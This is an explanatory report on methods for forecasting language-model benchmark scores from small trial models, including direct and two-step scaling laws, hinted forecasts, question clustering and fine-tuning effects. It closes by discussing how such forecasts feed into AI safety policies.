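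They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For the main law, they used 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOPs and tested it on larger ones. The average prediction error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, or 4.7 percent of the true score. The error was 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge, and the largest was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

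Krajewski and colleagues then compared the direct law with two-step fits, which predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. The direct law's average relative error was 2.0 percent, against 6.4 percent for the two-step fit with a sigmoid and 6.7 percent for the one with a straight line. They attributed the larger errors to the second step magnifying any mistake in the first. They describe these figures as averages over all benchmarks, but the 2.0 percent matches the mean for only five multiple-choice benchmarks in their detailed results. The direct law's advantage may therefore not extend to the other seven benchmarks.

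Errors compound across the two steps in practice. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested a two-step forecast as a baseline and, in one version, fitted the sigmoid using measurements from larger models, which a developer would not normally have. The sigmoid fitted well, but over a long enough extrapolation, a small error in the forecast of bits per byte caused a large error in the predicted accuracy. The MMLU example above shows the same sensitivity on a smaller scale.

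But compounding probably does not explain the whole gap. Krajewski and colleagues' two-step sigmoid missed by an average of 4.7 points on targets with at most 6.7 times the compute of the runs used for fitting. AI2's ladder missed by about 4 points on targets with 80 and 200 times the compute. The comparison is rough because the models and benchmarks differ. Still, if the number of steps were the main problem, the ladder would probably have done much worse, since it extrapolated much further. AI2's large supply of checkpoints for fitting the second step may have helped.

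Krajewski and colleagues also tested a more flexible direct formula with six constants. Its error on the same comparison was 2.7 percent, well below that of either two-step fit, so the direct law's advantage does not come simply from having few constants.

| | AI2's ladder | Apple's main direct law |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Parameters and tokens | Training compute |
| Constants per benchmark | 9 | 2 |
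| Target's compute, relative to the largest run in the fit | About 80 and 200 times | Up to 6.7 times |
| Target's tokens per parameter | About 570 and 385 | 20 |
| Benchmarks | 8, all multiple-choice | 12, including mathematics and code |
| Average error | 3.8 and 4.2 points | 2.0 points |

The two methods were therefore tested on quite different problems. Like Meta's forecast, the main direct law cannot account for over-training, so Krajewski and colleagues offer a second version:

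−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

They held out their largest runs and all runs at 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio they trained. The average error was 1.8 points, or 6.4 percent of the true score. That is encouraging, but 160 tokens per parameter is below the highest ratio in AI2's ladder, and further below the ratios of its target models. The most direct way to settle the question would be to run both methods on the same small models and the same distant, over-trained target, but nobody seems to have done this.

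Krajewski and colleagues published a version of their paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Its abstract keeps the two-parameter law and the factor of 6.7 but omits the claim that the direct approach extrapolates better than the two-step approach. That claim is best treated as a result for one set of models over a short extrapolation.

Two-step forecasts can also be accurate when extrapolating a moderate distance. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted a power law from compute to task loss and a sigmoid from task loss to accuracy for each of 17 tasks, then used the average to predict CORE, a combined score over 22 tasks. The forecast for a held-out model was 0.3837, and the true score was 0.3865. Because this is a forecast of an average, errors on single tasks could have cancelled, as they did for Gadre and colleagues.

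For some benchmarks the direct law is easier to apply. A multiple-choice question has one correct answer text, and its loss is easy to measure. A programming or math problem can have many correct solutions, so it is less obvious which loss to use as the intermediate step. Krajewski and colleagues fit the direct law to HumanEval and GSM8K in the same way as to the other benchmarks. They also extended it to repeated attempts at programming problems, with an average error of 2.8 points on held-out data.

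A third approach groups a benchmark's questions before fitting anything, because overall accuracy mixes easy questions that small models already answer with hard ones on which they make no visible progress. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu et al., 2026) sorts questions into clusters, predicts performance on the clusters that scale predictably, and then maps that result to the full benchmark. Its predictions for a model with 70 billion parameters had an average error of 1.55 percent over eight benchmarks.

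The direct law needs small models that score measurably better than chance. Krajewski and colleagues discarded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because noise in those scores disturbed the fit. When they trained on C4 alone, which contains little code or mathematics, their models stayed at chance on those subjects, so there was no trend to extrapolate. A two-step fit can still track the task loss of such models, but until accuracy rises there is no evidence of where the sigmoid starts to turn upwards.

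## Forecasting capabilities that small models do not show

On a hard benchmark, every trial model a developer can afford to train may score near zero, which leaves no trend to extend. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is now easy for the best models, but it shows how this can happen. In the Delphi series of base models, every model trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs solved between 0.5 and 2 percent of the problems, while the largest, trained with 10^23, solved 25.9 percent. The small models' scores alone would have been about as consistent with the largest model scoring 2 percent as with it scoring 80 percent.

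Small models do not show many of the capabilities that safety teams most want to foresee. If a small model never completes a cyberattack, its success rate of zero gives no indication of how often a model trained with a thousand times the compute would succeed.

### Borrowing the curve from stronger models

Delphi comes from Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. Will Held and the Marin community presented it in May 2026 under the title *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), it consists of 81 small runs of 3×10^18 to 4×10^20 FLOPs for fitting the scaling law and seven larger runs for testing it.

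Marin registered a forecast of the largest run's final loss in advance. According to the model card for one of the smaller models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2 percent and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. Marin trained the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, on 628 billion tokens. That is about 25 tokens per parameter, so the forecast extrapolated far in compute but did not test over-training.

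Advance registration makes this stronger evidence than a retrospective fit. Researchers who already have the target's result can still choose the formula, the runs to include and the benchmarks to report, and even honest researchers can find a choice reasonable because it happened to work. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to Delphi's small runs and missed the losses of the seven large runs by 0.149 on average, about eight times the 0.018 error of Marin's own forecast. Someone who tried both formulas after seeing the results could report only the better one.

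*Meta Models* also reduced the average error to 0.009 by correcting the formula with a neural network designed for prediction from tabular data. But the test was retrospective, and the error on the largest run was 0.032.

One successful preregistered forecast could still be luck. In May 2026, Percy Liang of Stanford University reported a second attempt in the post *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026). This model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters (here 16 of 129 billion) on each token. Its loss was lower than the 2.252 Marin had preregistered, which is good for the model but is still a forecasting error.

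The 0.2 percent figure is for loss. Marin forecasts MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K scores in two steps. The second step uses a sigmoid, which can't be fitted to Delphi's own small models because their scores stay near chance up to about 10^21 FLOPs, so Marin fits it to models from outside the suite.

The forecast depends heavily on those outside models. *Hinted Scaling Laws*, a November 2026 paper from a team at Stanford, repeated the GSM8K forecast without them. The fitted curve was essentially flat at zero, and the forecasts for the largest model were 16 to 24 points too low. A developer training the strongest model so far has no better models to include in the fit.

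### Giving small models part of the solution

The Stanford team's own method gets a signal out of the small models by making the benchmark easier. It gives the model a hint, whose strength H can vary continuously, with H = 0 being the original benchmark. They tried three kinds:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt.
- Masking shows the whole solution with a random share of its words hidden.
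- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. It adds the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens, multiplied by H, to the small model's own scores.

The worked solutions leave out the final answer, so the model still has to finish the problem. Accuracy rose smoothly with H, even for models that scored near zero without a hint. With half the words masked, every Delphi model from 9×10^18 FLOPs upwards scored above 7 percent on GSM8K. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at each hint level, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as more compute.

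The next step is to fit one formula to the small models' scores at all hint levels together:

Acc = max(F, l + (u − l)/(1 + exp(−z))), with z = β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃

In this equation, l and u are the lower and upper limits of an S-curve, and F is a floor for models at the noise level. β₁ is the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, β₂ is the effect of the hint, and β₃ sets where the curve starts to rise. To forecast a larger model's score on the original benchmark, one enters that model's compute and sets H to zero.

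Hints make the differences between small models easier to measure, as an example with invented constants shows. Suppose the curve runs from 0 to 1, β₁ is 1.5, β₂ is 6, and a model with 10^20 FLOPs has z = −5 without a hint. It would then score 0.7 percent, and a model with 10^19 FLOPs would score 0.15 percent. This difference is hard to detect with a few hundred questions. A hint of H = 0.5 adds 3 to z, which raises the scores to 12 and 3 percent. That difference is easy to measure and can be used to estimate β₁. A model with 10^23 FLOPs has 1,000 times the compute of the 10^20 model, so without a hint its z is −5 + 3 × 1.5 = −0.5 and its predicted score is 38 percent.

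The forecast thus relies on compute having the same effect on z with and without hints. The team found that this was roughly true, but the deviations were largest for models near the floor, which matter most for an early forecast.

Some ways of making a benchmark easier do not help forecasting. As a control, the team gave the model credit for the right answer in a fraction H of its attempts. Two models that score zero unaided then have the same score at every H, even if their abilities differ, and the forecasts were very poor. The team proved that no forecasting method can get more information from the resulting scores than from the original ones. A partial solution is more informative because a model needs some ability to use it.

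### How well hinted forecasts did

The main test used Delphi and GSM8K, with logit mixing. The teacher was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had the full solution in its prompt. The hinted law, fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, forecast the 10^23-FLOP model's score of 25.9 percent to within 3 points. A sigmoid fitted to the same models' ordinary scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs still left the sigmoid's forecast 12 points too low.

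The team repeated the hinted forecast with nine different sets of small models. The average error was 3.3 points, and the largest was 6.6, when the biggest model in the fit used 0.03 percent of the target's compute. Each forecast used scores averaged over three copies of each small model, trained from different random starting points. With one copy at each of Delphi's original budgets, the average error rose to 10.2 points. The lower error therefore requires a ladder that uses more compute than the usual one.

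Truncation and masking, which need no teacher, worked less well with Delphi. Under truncation, models below 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12 percent even when given the whole solution. Over long extrapolations, masking gave forecasts that were too low and truncation gave forecasts that were too high, so the team averaged the two. This worked here because the errors were in opposite directions, which may not be true on another benchmark.

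The team also tested four families of fine-tuned models, Google's Gemma-3 and three generations of Alibaba's Qwen, on AIME (a mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). Across these families and Delphi, hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

Part of that gap arises because the ordinary sigmoid predicts badly when it has nothing to fit. Given the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100 percent on AIME, but that model scored 12 percent. Most forecasters would have rejected that prediction. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. It was also closer in 17 of 19 comparisons, so the improvement isn't due to just a few absurd cases.

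Delphi is the only family that is a true ladder with a single data recipe, so the other families are a rougher test. The main results also leave out cases where even the largest model scored zero, so they provide little evidence about how often the method forecasts a capability that then fails to appear.

### What hinting requires

Truncation and masking need a correct worked solution to every problem. GSM8K includes these, but for the harder benchmarks the team had frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, write solutions, kept the correct ones and had a model remove the answers. They used 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they could keep only questions they could generate a correct solution for. Logit mixing needs a teacher model that is clearly stronger than the models being tested. In the form the team used, the teacher must also have the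 same tokenizer as those models.

Hinting can therefore forecast when a developer's models will be able to do something that a person or another model can already do. That is often enough for a developer behind the frontier. At the frontier, there may be no stronger model to supply the solutions, so experts would have to write them. Hinting cannot forecast performance on problems that nobody has solved, because there is no solution to reveal.

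For tasks that take many steps, the paper suggests replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish from there. It does not test this method, nor does it test hinting on safety evaluations. Hints could still make those evaluations cheaper by reducing the number of attempts needed. On seven models that all scored below 1 percent on AIME, one hinted attempt per problem ranked the models about as accurately as five ordinary attempts. The paper estimates that a single attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs 3,000 to 5,000 dollars, so a similar reduction in attempts there could save thousands of dollars.

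### Sorting the questions first

To form their clusters of questions, Xu and colleagues at ByteDance had each small model attempt every question 100 times, and recorded how the success rate changed with model size. They then grouped questions with similar records and fitted a curve to each group:

Acc = g + (1 − g)·exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

where g is the score from guessing and c keeps the curve from reaching 100 percent.

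The grouping matters because a law for average loss can't be converted directly into a law for average accuracy. Suppose a model gets one question right 90 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time. Its average accuracy is 45.5 percent, but the success rate that corresponds to its average loss is only 9.5 percent. If the questions in a group are about equally difficult, the two figures are nearly equal.

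For the 70-billion-parameter target, the method's average error was 1.55 points, compared with 5.29 for a two-step forecast that first predicts loss, and its largest error on any benchmark was 2.68 points. The method was less accurate on a mixture-of-experts model, using groups derived from ordinary models, with an average error of 3.11 points and a largest error of 8.11.

The forecast must also account for groups of questions without a usable trend. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, these groups contained nearly half of the questions. Xu and colleagues predict the score on the remaining questions and convert it into a score for the whole benchmark with a smooth curve, which they calibrate on existing models such as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. So this method, too, gets some of its information about the hardest questions from models that can already answer them.

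### What fine-tuning changes

Most of these forecasts are for base models, which developers fine-tune before release. For heavily over-trained models, fine-tuning can reverse the benefit of the extra data. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the training run of OLMo-1B, an AI2 model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3 percent worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and about 2 percent worse on ARC than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. Its overall performance was level with that of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint.

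Checkpoints from one run differ in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens. Springer and colleagues therefore also trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. The longer a model had trained, the more the same fine-tuning raised its loss on ordinary web text. Adding random noise to the parameters also raised the loss more in models that had trained longer, which suggests that longer training makes a model more sensitive to parameter changes in general. Gentler fine-tuning reduces the damage, but it can also leave the model worse at the new task. For four of six fine-tuning datasets, loss on web text eventually worsened with longer pretraining even at the learning rate that was best for the new task.

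The decline did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the 1-billion-parameter model got worse at more than 2,000. The larger model may be more robust, or it may not have been trained long enough to decline. The smallest Llama 3, at nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, is close to the range where the smaller OLMo got worse.

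Scaling laws in the usual form cannot predict this decline, because their data term only shrinks as the number of tokens grows. A developer who plans to over-train a small model that heavily would be wise to fine-tune the ladder models too and check whether the trend still holds.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimated what good fine-tuning can achieve at a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected scores for about 5,000 existing models and evaluated another 2,400. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, placed so that 98 percent of the models score below it. At 10^24 FLOPs, this boundary was 83 percent on IFEval (following precise instructions), 56 percent on MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) and 54 percent on the hardest level of MATH (competition problems).

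Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a sigmoid boundary fitted to models from one period still held for the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 points of the intended 98 percent. This is an easier test than forecasting a score. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by an average of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. They compared the periods only over the range of compute that both covered, so the result doesn't show that the boundary extends to larger models.

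The boundary for mathematics kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end, while the boundary on MMLU-Pro rose from 15 to 52 percent. Better fine-tuning probably explains much of the rise. Some of it is presumably due to over-training, because these figures hold the number of parameters fixed but not the compute, and developers have been training small models on more and more data. Consistent with this, when Zhang and colleagues compared models at equal compute, the mathematics boundary rose mainly at the high end.

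Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following. So a ladder forecast for a base model is a reasonable guide to how much the finished model will know, but it can greatly understate how well that model will solve problems.

### Use in safety decisions

OpenAI argued in its 2023 GPT-4 report that predicting capabilities matters for safety, and said it planned to register forecasts for more capabilities before training large models. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for informal forecasts of whether further training would improve a model's test results before the next full round of testing.

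The European Union's Code of Practice also calls for forecasts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), companies estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and explain their assumptions. Companies choose the forecasting method. A ladder fit could supply at most part of the answer, since it predicts a score at a given scale, not a date.

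No developer seems to have published a case in which a ladder forecast decided a safety measure. One obstacle is scale. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the safety chapter applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs, a hundred times the compute of the largest Delphi model. A company could start from larger trial runs, but nobody has publicly tested hinted forecasts at that scale. The direction of the error also matters more for safety decisions than for budgeting. The ordinary sigmoid's forecast for Delphi was 13 points too low, and a similar error for a dangerous capability would make the model seem safer than it is.

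METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, extrapolates over time instead. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that the length of the (mostly software) tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. Such a trend includes improvements in fine-tuning and needs no ladder, but developers can't use it to predict what a particular training run will produce.
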